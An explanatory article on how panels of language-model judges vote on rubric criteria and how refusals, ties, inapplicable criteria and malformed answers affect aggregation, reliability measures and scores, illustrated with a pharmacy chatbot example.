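# Multi-criteria voting by language-model judges: refusals, inapplicable criteria and reliability

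## How language models judge by criteria

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text that another language model wrote. It receives one text, or two side by side, with an instruction on what to decide, and returns a label from a small fixed set, such as yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or "A" or "B". Researchers also call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang stress in *JudgeSense* (2026) that "judge" always refers to the model that decides, never the model whose output is being evaluated.

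People turned to language-model judges because no simple program can check a travel blog post the way it can check a multiple-choice answer, and paying people to read thousands of posts takes time and money. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the idea. It found that strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. It also named two advantages of these judges, which are that they can work at scale and can explain their verdicts in writing. The advantage of scale has held up. In autumn 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch put 5,003 questions to each of three low-priced judges, for between about $2 and $20 per judge, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The explanations deserve more caution. Rao and Callison-Burch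 require one with every verdict in *Autorubric* (2026), their software framework for this kind of judging, but they treat it as an after-the-fact rationalisation that does not replace human review.

Language-model judges are used mainly in benchmarks and in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. HealthBench, for example, grades chatbots' replies to medical questions against written criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small open model this way on 402 prompts (a fifth of them held back for validation), each with about seven yes-or-no criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Judging for fifty training steps cost about $12. The average score on the validation prompts rose from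 0.756 to 0.795, but they had used those same prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints. When a second judge graded fresh responses, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. A judge's errors do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge marks as good, even when the judge is wrong.

### Written criteria

A judge can work from an open question such as "which answer is better?" and apply its own idea of quality. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judging by such implicit criteria from judging by explicit, structured ones. A list of explicit criteria is called a rubric, a term from school assessment. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, classify rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric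 yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as clarity and accuracy. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into statements, and the judge answers only yes or no to each.

The finer divisions show where a response fails and let researchers measure how reliable each criterion is, but they also add work. Autorubric sends a separate request for every combination of judge and criterion, so having three judges score a thousand responses on ten criteria means 30,000 requests. It does this to guard against the halo effect, long familiar from human grading, in which a good impression on one dimension raises the marks on the others. Other pipelines show the judge the whole rubric at once. When Rao and Callison-Burch tried both modes, the individual figures changed but their main conclusions did not. The choice still affects missing answers, because when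 one request covers the whole rubric, a single refusal removes that judge's scores on every criterion for that response.

### One response or two

A judge can assess one response by itself (pointwise judging) or compare two and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise judging). *JudgeStealer* (2026) gives these definitions and notes that a reward model can also do both. A reward model is a network trained on preference data to output a score. Its criteria come from that data, whereas a prompted judge takes its criteria from the instruction and can switch to new ones immediately.

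Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring each one separately. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring the personality traits of models, note that picking the friendlier of two responses is simpler than giving each a friendliness score that stays consistent across a whole dataset. Zheng and colleagues add that absolute scores probably shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, and that they can miss small differences. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute standard, such as rubric grading and rewards.

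Tests of judges also use either pairwise comparisons or single ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses both kinds of benchmark. In the pairwise benchmarks, which exclude ties, a judge is correct when it gives the higher score to the response that humans or GPT-4 preferred. In the single-rating benchmarks, the judge's scores should correlate with reference ratings.

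### Judges, criteria and cases

When several judges apply several criteria, the results form a table with three dimensions: judge, criterion and case. A case is one response in pointwise judging and one pair of responses in pairwise judging. Suppose a pharmacy tests its chatbot with three judges, who check whether each response states the correct maximum dose, agrees with the attached leaflet, and asks for the child's weight. In case 1, an adult asks how much paracetamol is safe in a day. In case 2, a parent asks how much would harm a toddler, and the leaflet is missing from the file.

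| Case | Criterion | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adult | Correct dose | met | met | unmet |
| 1. Adult | Agrees with leaflet | met | met | malformed |
| 1. Adult | Asks for child's weight | not applicable | not applicable | unmet |
| 2. Toddler | Correct dose | unmet | refusal | met |
| 2. Toddler | Agrees with leaflet | cannot assess | refusal | cannot assess |
| 2. Toddler | Asks for child's weight | met | refusal | met |

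Ten of the eighteen cells hold a usable vote. The other eight are empty for four different reasons.

"Not applicable" means that the criterion does not bear on the case, as when an adult asks about an adult's dose and no child is involved. Judge 3 marked the same cell "unmet", which looks like an ordinary vote and penalises the response for omitting something nobody needed. "Cannot assess" means that the criterion does bear on the case but the judge lacks the information to apply it. Autorubric gives missing attachments and garbled text as examples. A refusal occurs when a judge or its provider declines to evaluate, usually because of the content, as Judge 2 did with everything about the toddler. Malformed output is an answer that the software cannot read as any permitted verdict, such as Judge 3's "mostly, apart from the last line".

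In pairwise judging, a judge can also declare a tie. If two responses both state the correct dose, a judge asked which is more accurate may answer "equal". This is more informative than "not applicable" because it means the judge applied the criterion and found no difference. However, neither answer counts as a vote in a pipeline that requires an A or a B.

Judge 2's refusals are all in case 2, so the panel loses a third of its answers on the more dangerous question and none on the harmless one. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that refusals in real evaluations also cluster on sensitive topics, so the remaining verdicts are not a random sample.

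### How pipelines merge the answers

Few pipelines record all of these answers separately. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), a method that infers written criteria from people's past choices, gives the judge three options per criterion: first response preferred, second preferred, or not relevant. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) also records A, B or "N/A", and counts ties as "N/A". The Feedback Forensics toolkit stores A, B, both, neither and invalid, but leaves out the last three when it computes how often a criterion applies.

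The wording of the options sometimes merges "cannot assess" with "not applicable". For rating scales, Rao and Callison-Burch offer a single choice labelled "Cannot assess / not applicable". Autorubric instructs the judge to use its "not applicable" option only when missing attachments or garbled text prevent it from answering, and to choose the closest level when a submission is merely a poor fit. That leaves no clear way to report that a criterion is irrelevant. The instructions can also allow too few answers. In the JudgeSense tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to answer yes or no when asked whether a statement was correct, and it returned "UNCLEAR" four times. This answer amounts to "cannot assess", but the instructions did not allow it and the software recorded it as malformed.

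Ties can also result from judges' tendency to favour whichever response comes first. To control for this, Zheng and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. In a test designed to be hard, with near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24%. A recorded tie can therefore mean that two responses are equally good, or only that the judge's verdict depended on their order.

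Bellibatlu and colleagues separate refusals from malformed output by reading the status code returned with each answer. The code varies by provider: Anthropic reports a refusal, OpenAI-compatible services a content filter, and Google a safety or recitation stop. Software that checks for only one of these codes would find no refusals from the other providers' models. An answer that declines in ordinary prose, without the code, is counted as malformed. The distinction mattered, however, for one judge on medical texts, whose formatting failure rate was 22.4% among the requests it attempted but would have been 41.7% with refusals counted as failures.

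### When the judged response is a refusal

A judge's own refusal is easy to confuse with a refusal in the response it is judging. Chatbots also decline requests, and a judge can be asked whether they did. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, has a judge label each response as an abstention or not. On 200 responses, the judge differed from the majority of three human annotators only four times, each time labeling a response as an abstention when the humans did not. All 200 labels are usable votes, including those on responses in which the agent did nothing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also keeps the two apart. It uses one judge to detect abstention by the tested model, and the researchers deal separately with invalid output from the judge that checks correctness. "Refuses to answer the question" can itself be a criterion, as it is in Feedback Forensics, where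 human voters on general chatbot comparisons tended slightly to prefer the other response.

### Coverage, accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Three measures describe how a criterion performs with a given judge. Suppose the pharmacy applies one more criterion, "the response tells the user when to see a doctor", to 200 responses that pharmacists have already labelled. The judge answers "met" or "unmet" on 120 of them. On the other 80, it gives 60 "not applicable" answers, 12 "cannot assess" answers, 5 refusals and 3 malformed answers.

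Coverage is the share of cases with a usable vote, here 120/200, or 60%. It depends on both the criterion, which drew 60 "not applicable" answers, and the judge, which gave 8 refusals or malformed answers where a different judge might have given a usable vote. Findeis and colleagues call this quantity relevance, while ResearcherBench, a benchmark of AI research assistants, uses "coverage" for the weighted share of criteria that a response meets.

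Accuracy is the share of usable votes that match the reference label. Clifford and colleagues define it this way, over covered cases only. If 90 of the 120 usable votes match, accuracy is 75%. Dividing by all 200 would give 45%, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for lucky agreement. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

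in which the two sides actually agree on a share $p_o$ of the cases, and would agree by luck on a share $p_e$ if both kept their overall proportions but handed out labels at random. Say the judge and the pharmacists each marked 90 of the 120 responses "met" and 30 "unmet". They would then agree by chance on "met" with probability (90/120)², or 0.5625, and on "unmet" with probability (30/120)², or 0.0625, which makes $p_e$ 0.625. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.33. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Had both sides split evenly between the two labels, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and the same 75% accuracy would give a kappa of 0.5. Findeis and colleagues fix $p_e$ at 0.5 in their pairwise work, because they shuffle the order of the responses, and multiply kappa by coverage to get a single figure that they call strength.

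Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can change how reliable a judge appears. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on university chemistry answers, the judge reached 93.1% accuracy on one criterion across 29 answers, but kappa was exactly 0. Nearly all the students had met that criterion, so a judge that marked everyone "met" would have been just as accurate. On another criterion, which gave credit for a partial explanation, accuracy was 15.6% and kappa was −0.385 because the judge repeatedly gave credit that the human grader had withheld.

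Turning a table like the pharmacy's into one verdict per case raises three questions. The first is how to combine the votes. On the toddler's dose, one judge voted "met" and another "unmet", so a simple majority gives no verdict. The second is how to handle empty cells. No judge could check case 2 against the leaflet, and the pharmacy might drop that criterion, fail the response or look for another judge. The third is how to weight criteria that apply to different shares of the cases, for instance whether one that is right 90% of the time but applies to 10% of cases should count for more than one that is right 65% of the time and applies to nearly all of them.

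## What voting theory says about panels of judges

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) describes how often a majority of jurors is right when a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the jurors think. It assumes that all jurors have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that their errors are independent, so one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, adding jurors while keeping their number odd makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most of them land on the correct side.

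For an odd number of judges $n$, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, then all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Majority accuracy rises to 83.7% with five such judges and 90.1% with nine.

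Suppose one of the three judges abstains, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. The other two are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and split the remaining 42%. A coin toss settles half of the splits correctly, so accuracy is 49% plus 21%, or 70%, the same as for a single judge. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that when ties are settled by coin toss, an even panel of any size is exactly as accurate as the odd panel with one fewer judge. Losing one judge therefore lowers the accuracy of a panel of three by 8.4 percentage points but doesn't change that of a panel of four.

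### Judges who make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to meet. Judges that never see one another's votes can still make the same mistake if a common cause misleads them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives shared evidence and shared concepts as examples. Language-model judges read the same response, usually under the same instruction, and were trained on overlapping text.

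Suppose three-quarters of the pharmacy's responses are straightforward, and each judge gets 90% of them right. The other quarter contain a confident falsehood, and each judge gets only 10% of those right. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority of three is right on 97.2% of the straightforward responses and 2.8% of the misleading ones, or 73.6% overall. No panel of such judges can exceed 75%, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong about the misleading quarter. Real panels seem to resemble this example more than Condorcet's ideal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

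Asking one model the same question many times has the same limit. Sasahara and colleagues point out that even when repeated samples are independent for a given case, more samples make a wrong majority more likely if the model is usually wrong about that case. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In their simulation of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time, all fourteen were wrong on about one question in 66 when the correlation in their underlying tendency to err was 0.5. With independent advisers, that would happen on about one question in twenty million.

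Correlation does not always lower accuracy, though. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers in which all three are right together 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the remaining 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are strongly correlated, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than with independent advisers, because two wrong advisers never outvote a right one. The average correlation alone is therefore not enough to determine how much accuracy a panel has lost.

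Majority voting can also work poorly when judges differ in accuracy. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the pharmacy would do better to use the best judge alone. It could also weight each vote by the logarithm of that judge's odds of being right, which here would let the best judge overrule the other two.

### Ties, quorums and stricter rules

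A panel with an odd number of judges can tie when one vote is missing, so a pipeline that never needed a tie-breaking rule may need one. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges vote on individual assertions. Leaving out any one judge produced ties that the omitted judge's vote had been settling.

A coin toss favours neither side, but the verdict can change from one run to the next. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for grading work against experts' criteria, instead fails a criterion unless a strict majority passes it. Rao and Callison-Burch also offer two rules in Autorubric that do not depend on a majority. Under unanimity, a criterion passes only if every judge votes to pass it, and under an any-vote rule one such vote is enough. The table shows how often each rule passes a response if the judges are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, whether or not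 the response meets the criterion.

| Rule | Three judges: good response passes | Three judges: bad response passes | Two judges: good response passes | Two judges: bad response passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, coin toss for ties | 78.4% | 21.6% | 70% | 30% |
| Majority, ties fail | 78.4% | 21.6% | 49% | 9% |
| Unanimity | 34.3% | 2.7% | 49% | 9% |
| Any vote | 97.3% | 65.7% | 91% | 51% |

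Losing a judge makes unanimity more lenient and the any-vote rule stricter. If ties fail, it also turns majority rule into unanimity, and more than half of the good responses fail. The pharmacy might accept that for the toddler's dose in order to let fewer bad responses through. But if it counts a refusal as a "no" under unanimity, a single refusal fails the response.

Larger panels can have this problem even without a tie. Suppose two of five judges refuse, and the pipeline still requires three votes to pass a criterion because three is a majority of five. The remaining three judges must then all vote to pass, and a good response passes 34.3% of the time. The response would pass 78.4% of the time if the pipeline required a majority of the votes cast.

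A quorum is the minimum number of usable votes that a verdict requires. Some pipelines change the voting rule when votes are missing instead of withholding the verdict. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judges' scores. When one judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark excludes that judge and averages the other two scores, since two judges have no majority. It therefore scores models from the judges' companies under a different rule from their competitors. For scores of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. On two of the benchmark's measures, switching from the median to the mean would change more than half of the three-judge scores by over 0.05.

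The number of votes cast is also a crude guide to whether a verdict is safe. If the judges are independent and equally accurate, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, only the margin matters. With judges who are right 70% of the time, each vote of lead multiplies the odds of being right by 7/3. A 2–1 verdict is right 70% of the time, a 2–0 verdict 84.5%, and a 3–0 verdict 92.7%. Sasahara and colleagues calculate the same 84.5% for an 8–6 split among fourteen advisers. If one of three judges refuses, the other two are therefore more reliable when they agree than a 2–1 vote of the full panel, but their votes give no guidance when they disagree. Requiring a lead of two votes would distinguish these two cases, but a quorum of two would not. If the judges share errors, all of these percentages are too high.

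### Combining by criterion or by judge

A panel with several criteria can take a majority vote on each criterion and then combine the results, or work out each judge's overall verdict and then take the majority verdict. Suppose the pharmacy requires a response to include both the correct dose and advice on when to see a doctor.

| | Correct dose | When to see a doctor | Both met |
|---|---|---|---|
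| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the response passes if the pharmacy counts the votes on each criterion separately. But all three judges have reasoned without a mistake in logic, and two of them think the response should fail, so it fails if the pharmacy counts each judge's overall verdict instead.

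Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts (1986–1993). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell their example of three judges deciding a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges vote in the same pattern as in the table, so the defendant loses if the court votes on each issue but wins if it votes directly on liability. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit renamed it the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from several premises to a conclusion. In another of their examples, a majority of workers accept each of three reasons for giving up a pay rise, yet every worker rejects the sacrifice. Similarly, three judges could each find a different fault in a response, and a panel that combined their votes criterion by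 criterion would pass it even though every judge would fail it.

Autorubric and *AsymmetryZero* both combine by criterion, which is the more lenient order when a response must meet every criterion. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time on each of two criteria, a response that meets both passes 61.5% of the time when the panel combines by criterion and 48.5% when it combines by judge. A response that meets only one wrongly passes 16.9% of the time by criterion and 11.4% by judge. Which order makes fewer mistakes therefore depends partly on what share of responses meet both criteria. It also depends on the judges' skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voting on the conclusion works better when people judge the conclusion more reliably than the premises.

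Missing votes are another reason to combine votes by criterion. If a judge approves of the advice about doctors but cannot check the dose, it has no overall verdict, so a panel that combines by judge loses that judge's vote on the advice. If the judge disapproves of the advice, it can fail the response without checking the dose. Combining by judge therefore drops judges that might have passed the response and keeps those that fail it, while combining by criterion counts the vote on the advice in either case.

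The two orders conflict because the panel reduces its votes to yes-or-no verdicts partway through. A plain average of the six votes in the table is two-thirds in either order, although the two orders can give different averages when cells are empty. A pharmacy deciding whether to send a response must still turn that average into a yes or a no.

### Ways out of the dilemma

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule avoids the dilemma completely. If a rule works for every possible set of coherent individual votes and treats all voters alike and all propositions alike, its results cannot always settle every question, contain no contradictions, and include everything that follows from them. The pharmacy's votes illustrate why. Two judges support each of the statements "the dose is correct", "the response says when to see a doctor" and "the response does not do both", so a rule that treats all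 judges alike and all statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Either result is contradictory, since the third statement denies that the first two are both true, and rejecting all three means holding that the response does both things while denying that it does either.

Each solution gives up one of these requirements. Combining by criterion gives up equal treatment of propositions, because the votes on the criteria settle the overall verdict. The panel may therefore reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, as in the pharmacy's case. The people who write the rubric must also agree on which propositions come first, and those propositions must be logically independent. "The dose is correct" and "there are no factual errors" are not independent, because a wrong dose is a factual error.

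The panel could instead give one judge the final say, either on everything or only when the two orders conflict. The panel's verdicts would then be consistent, but it would repeat that judge's errors and leave cases undecided when that judge refused.

A panel that can leave questions open can instead accept a proposition only when a large enough majority supports it. With $k$ propositions, the share of votes must exceed $(k-1)/k$ to rule out contradictions. The pharmacy example has three propositions, counting the overall verdict, so each needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which on a panel of three means all of them. The panel in the example would therefore leave all three propositions open. This could work if a pharmacist reviewed the open cases, but their number would probably grow quickly with longer rubrics.

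The dilemma also disappears when the judges differ only in strictness, so that a stricter judge fails everything a more lenient one fails, and perhaps more. With an odd number of judges, the majority then matches the middle judge on every criterion and on the overall verdict, so the results are consistent. But nobody can guarantee that judges will disagree in this way. Letting them discuss the case might bring their views closer together and make each judge more accurate, but it would also make their errors less independent.

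Finally, the pharmacy could publish the majority judgment on each criterion alongside the majority overall verdict, even when they conflict. List and Pettit find this unattractive because such a set of judgments cannot guide action. A developer would learn that a response had failed overall but passed every criterion, and so would not know what to fix.

### Abstaining because others know more

Missing votes can also improve a decision. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains why people who want the right outcome may choose not to vote even when voting takes no time or money. In its example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative, which everyone wants only if it is cheap. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high.

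The uninformed voters should abstain, although voting for the status quo might seem better. A single vote matters only when the others are nearly tied. If all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, a near-tie can happen only when informed voters have chosen the alternative, which means that it is cheap. An uninformed voter should then vote for the alternative. But if all the uninformed voters do so, the same reasoning favours the status quo. If they all abstain, one of them could affect the result only by cancelling an informed voter's vote, so each is better off abstaining. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also called *The Swing Voter's Curse*, corrected an error in the proof of the general result, which still holds.

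The same arithmetic applies to panels that give every judge an equal vote. If one judge is right 95% of the time and two are guessing, the majority is right 72.5% of the time. If the two guessers answer "cannot assess" instead, accuracy rises to 95%. Adding two weaker, equally accurate judges to the 95% judge improves accuracy only if each is right more than about 81% of the time. A judge that is better than chance can therefore still lower the panel's accuracy, although weighting the votes properly would prevent this.

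The voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model know how well informed they are, share the same goal, and consider when their vote could change the outcome. A language-model judge usually answers a single request with no information about the other judges. It may guess confidently when it should abstain, or abstain when the other judges know even less. The pipeline's designer has to do the strategic reasoning for it, by testing each judge's accuracy and deciding whose votes to use. If the leaflet is missing for every judge, none of them is informed, so abstaining does not leave the decision to a better-informed judge.

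Abstaining can also be a mistake when another judge is biased. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model includes partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts. When partisans on one side outnumber those on the other, some uninformed voters do best to vote against the larger group and cancel its advantage. A judge that marks everything "met" acts like a partisan. Suppose it shares a panel with one judge that is always right and one that has no information. If the uninformed judge abstains, every response that fails the criterion produces a tie. If it always votes "unmet", it cancels the biased judge's vote and the accurate judge decides every case.

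Refusals fit the theory poorly because a judge may refuse over the subject of a case even when it could answer correctly. Its abstention then shifts the decision towards judges that may be less accurate. "Not applicable", by contrast, can be an informed answer. When the adult asked about paracetamol, two judges correctly said that the criterion about a child's weight did not apply, and the third marked it "unmet". A pipeline that treats the first two as abstentions lets the third fail the response on its own. If the pharmacy counted "not applicable" as a third answer and chose the answer with the most votes, the two correct judges would outvote the other one.

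## How missing votes change a score

When votes are missing, even a plain average depends on the order in which a pipeline averages over judges and criteria. Suppose two judges apply two criteria to one response, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "unmet". Judge 1 votes 1 on the first criterion and answers "not applicable" on the second. Judge 2 votes 0 on both.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Judge's average |
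|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | not applicable | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Criterion's average | 0.5 | 0 | |

The score is 0.50 if the pipeline averages each judge's votes first and then averages those results. It is 0.25 if the pipeline does the same by criterion, and 0.33 if it averages the three votes directly. If a response needs at least 0.50 to pass, this one passes only when the pipeline averages by judge.

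Each of these figures implies a guess about the missing vote. If that vote were $x$, the average of all four cells would be $(1+x)/4$, whether we averaged by judge or by criterion first. Averaging by judge gives the same result as setting $x$ to 1, judge 1's vote on the other criterion. Averaging by criterion is equivalent to setting $x$ to 0, judge 2's vote on the same criterion, and averaging all the votes is equivalent to setting it to one-third. Averaging by criterion therefore gives the better guess when some criteria are much harder to meet than others and the judges are about equally strict. Averaging by judge is better when the judges differ in strictness more than the criteria differ in difficulty.

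But if judge 1 is right that the second criterion does not apply, there is no missing vote to guess. Judge 2 was then wrong to give it a 0, and the score should use only the first criterion, which gives 0.50. A panel needs to decide whether a criterion applies before it averages the votes on it.

### Why votes go missing

How much a missing vote harms the score depends on why it is missing. Statisticians call a value missing completely at random when its absence is unrelated to the case, for example when a network fault loses one request in fifty. The remaining votes are then a fair sample, so the average is less precise but not biased.

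A value is, confusingly, called "missing at random" when its absence depends only on things the pipeline has recorded. Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 responses, 800 to everyday questions and 200 to questions about overdoses. A judge votes on all the everyday responses and passes 720. It refuses to vote on 160 of the overdose responses and passes 20 of the other 40. The pass rate among the votes cast is 740 out of 840, or 88.1%. If the judge refuses good and bad overdose responses equally often, about half of the refused ones would have passed too. Counting 80 of those 160 as passes gives 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. The pharmacy can make this correction because it knows the topic of every question.

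A value is missing not at random when its absence depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. The judge might refuse mainly when a response gives dangerous detail, and those are the responses it would have failed. If only 10% of the 160 refused responses deserved to pass, the true rate would be 75.6%. The recorded votes are the same in both situations, so the pharmacy cannot determine from them whether 82% or 75.6% is right. It needs outside information, such as a pharmacist's verdicts on some of the refused responses.

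The same answer can belong to different types of missing data. "Cannot assess" is probably harmless if leaflets went missing at random, but less so if they are missing mostly for new medicines, about which chatbots make more mistakes. A correct "not applicable" is not missing data in this sense, because there is no verdict to recover.

### Dropping, filling and replacing

Dropping the empty cell and averaging the rest is the easiest option, and it is right for criteria that do not apply. For refusals, it is right only if the missing votes would have resembled the others. It can also hide missing votes from anyone who reads only the summary. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, can run a question several times and average the results. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, if one of two runs is correct and the grader's verdict on the other is unreadable, the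 default average is 1.0. The summary then counts one scored sample and no unscored ones, although the log of individual runs still shows the failure.

Dropping every case with an empty cell makes the comparison consistent, since all remaining cases have the same criteria and judges. But with a large panel, it discards many cases. Three judges and ten criteria give thirty cells per case, and if each has an independent 2% chance of being empty, about 45% of cases have at least one gap. Dropping cases also changes what the score describes. If the pharmacy dropped every case in which the criterion about a child's weight did not apply, it would be testing only responses about children. Researchers make a similar choice when they prepare reference labels. For the preference questions in JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only comparisons with at least two human votes and a clear majority.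 This makes the labels firmer, but a judge's accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it handles close calls.

Counting an empty cell as a failure can make sense when a wrong pass is dangerous and a person will review whatever fails. It is misleading as a measure of the chatbot, because the chatbot loses marks for something the judge did. UK AISI's Inspect treats failures by the tested model and failures by the judge differently. If the tested model ignores the required format or refuses to answer, Inspect's standard scoring marks it wrong and keeps the case in the denominator. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect removes the case from the denominator. A run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict has an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two cases count, provided the user has told Inspect to continue after errors.

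In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested language models as graders of 631 German student responses in economics and medicine. Their rubric gives the lowest mark on every criterion to a student who made no serious attempt, which is reasonable because the student is at fault. But they also recorded the lowest value when a model failed to supply a rating, which can make the model look like a better grader than it is. The medical criteria mostly ask whether the student mentioned a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment, and the human raters often answered "no", so a missing rating recorded as "no" would often match theirs.

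Giving half a mark for a missing vote avoids the extremes of zero and full credit, but it is not neutral. It is a penalty if 90% of responses meet the criterion and a bonus if 10% do. In pairwise judging, giving each response half a vote is the same as recording a tie, even though no judge found the responses equal.

Imputation replaces the missing vote with an estimate, such as the criterion's usual pass rate or a prediction from the other judges' votes and the topic. It can correct for refusals that depend on recorded facts, as in the overdose example, but not for refusals that depend on the unseen verdict. Counting estimates as votes can also overstate agreement. If the pharmacy fills judge 2's gaps by copying the votes of judges 1 and 3, it will store a 2–0 verdict as 3–0. Statisticians reduce this problem by filling each gap several times with different plausible values and reporting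 how much the result varies.

The pharmacy could also try to get a real vote by asking the same judge again. This may fix malformed output, but it is less likely to help if the judge refused because of the subject. Users also need to check which steps the software repeats. Inspect does not automatically retry an unreadable verdict, and its setting for retrying after an error can rerun the whole sample, including the tested model's answer, so the new verdict may be about a different response.

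A substitute judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges score the same research reports, Gemini-3-Flash gave scores about 0.10 higher on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the more lenient judge took over whenever the other refused, responses on sensitive topics would seem better than they are. The pharmacy could estimate the difference by having both judges score some cases that neither refuses, although the difference might not be the same on sensitive cases.

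### Autorubric's four settings

Autorubric makes some of these choices explicit. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a penalty, and a verdict value $v_i$, which is 1 for "met" and 0 for "unmet". On a multiple-choice criterion, $v_i$ is the value attached to the chosen option. The normalized score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}\right)\right).$$

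The numerator adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, including penalties, and the denominator contains only the positive weights. The outer terms keep the result between 0 and 1. When the verdict is "cannot assess", the user can choose among four settings:

- SKIP, the default, removes the criterion from both the numerator and the denominator.
- ZERO treats the criterion as unmet, so it adds nothing to the numerator but stays in the denominator.
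- PARTIAL gives the criterion a value that the user chooses, such as 0.5.
- FAIL assumes the worst, which is "unmet" for a positive criterion and "met" for a penalty.

Suppose the pharmacy gives 10 points for the correct dose, 6 for agreeing with the leaflet and 4 for saying when to see a doctor, and subtracts 5 for false reassurance about an overdose. A response states the correct dose but does not mention a doctor. The table shows the response's score when the judge cannot check the leaflet, and when it also cannot assess the penalty.

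| Setting | Leaflet missing, no penalty | Leaflet and penalty both missing |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP | 10/14 = 0.71 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| ZERO | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| PARTIAL (0.5) | 13/20 = 0.65 | 10.5/20 = 0.53 |
| FAIL | 10/20 = 0.50 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

ZERO is lenient about penalties because an unmet penalty deducts no points. A response that the judge cannot check for false reassurance therefore gets the same score as one in which the judge found none. SKIP has the same effect here, because penalties were never in the denominator. Only FAIL deducts the full 5 points.

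SKIP also contains a guess. Its 0.71 is the score the response would get if it earned 71% of the leaflet's 6 points, the same share as on the other positive criteria. This guess can make scores hard to compare. A response that gives the correct dose and the advice about doctors but contradicts the leaflet scores 14/20, or 0.70, when the leaflet is attached, and 14/14, or 1, when it is missing. If these scores are used as rewards in training, SKIP could favour responses that leave the judge unable to assess the criteria they would otherwise fail.

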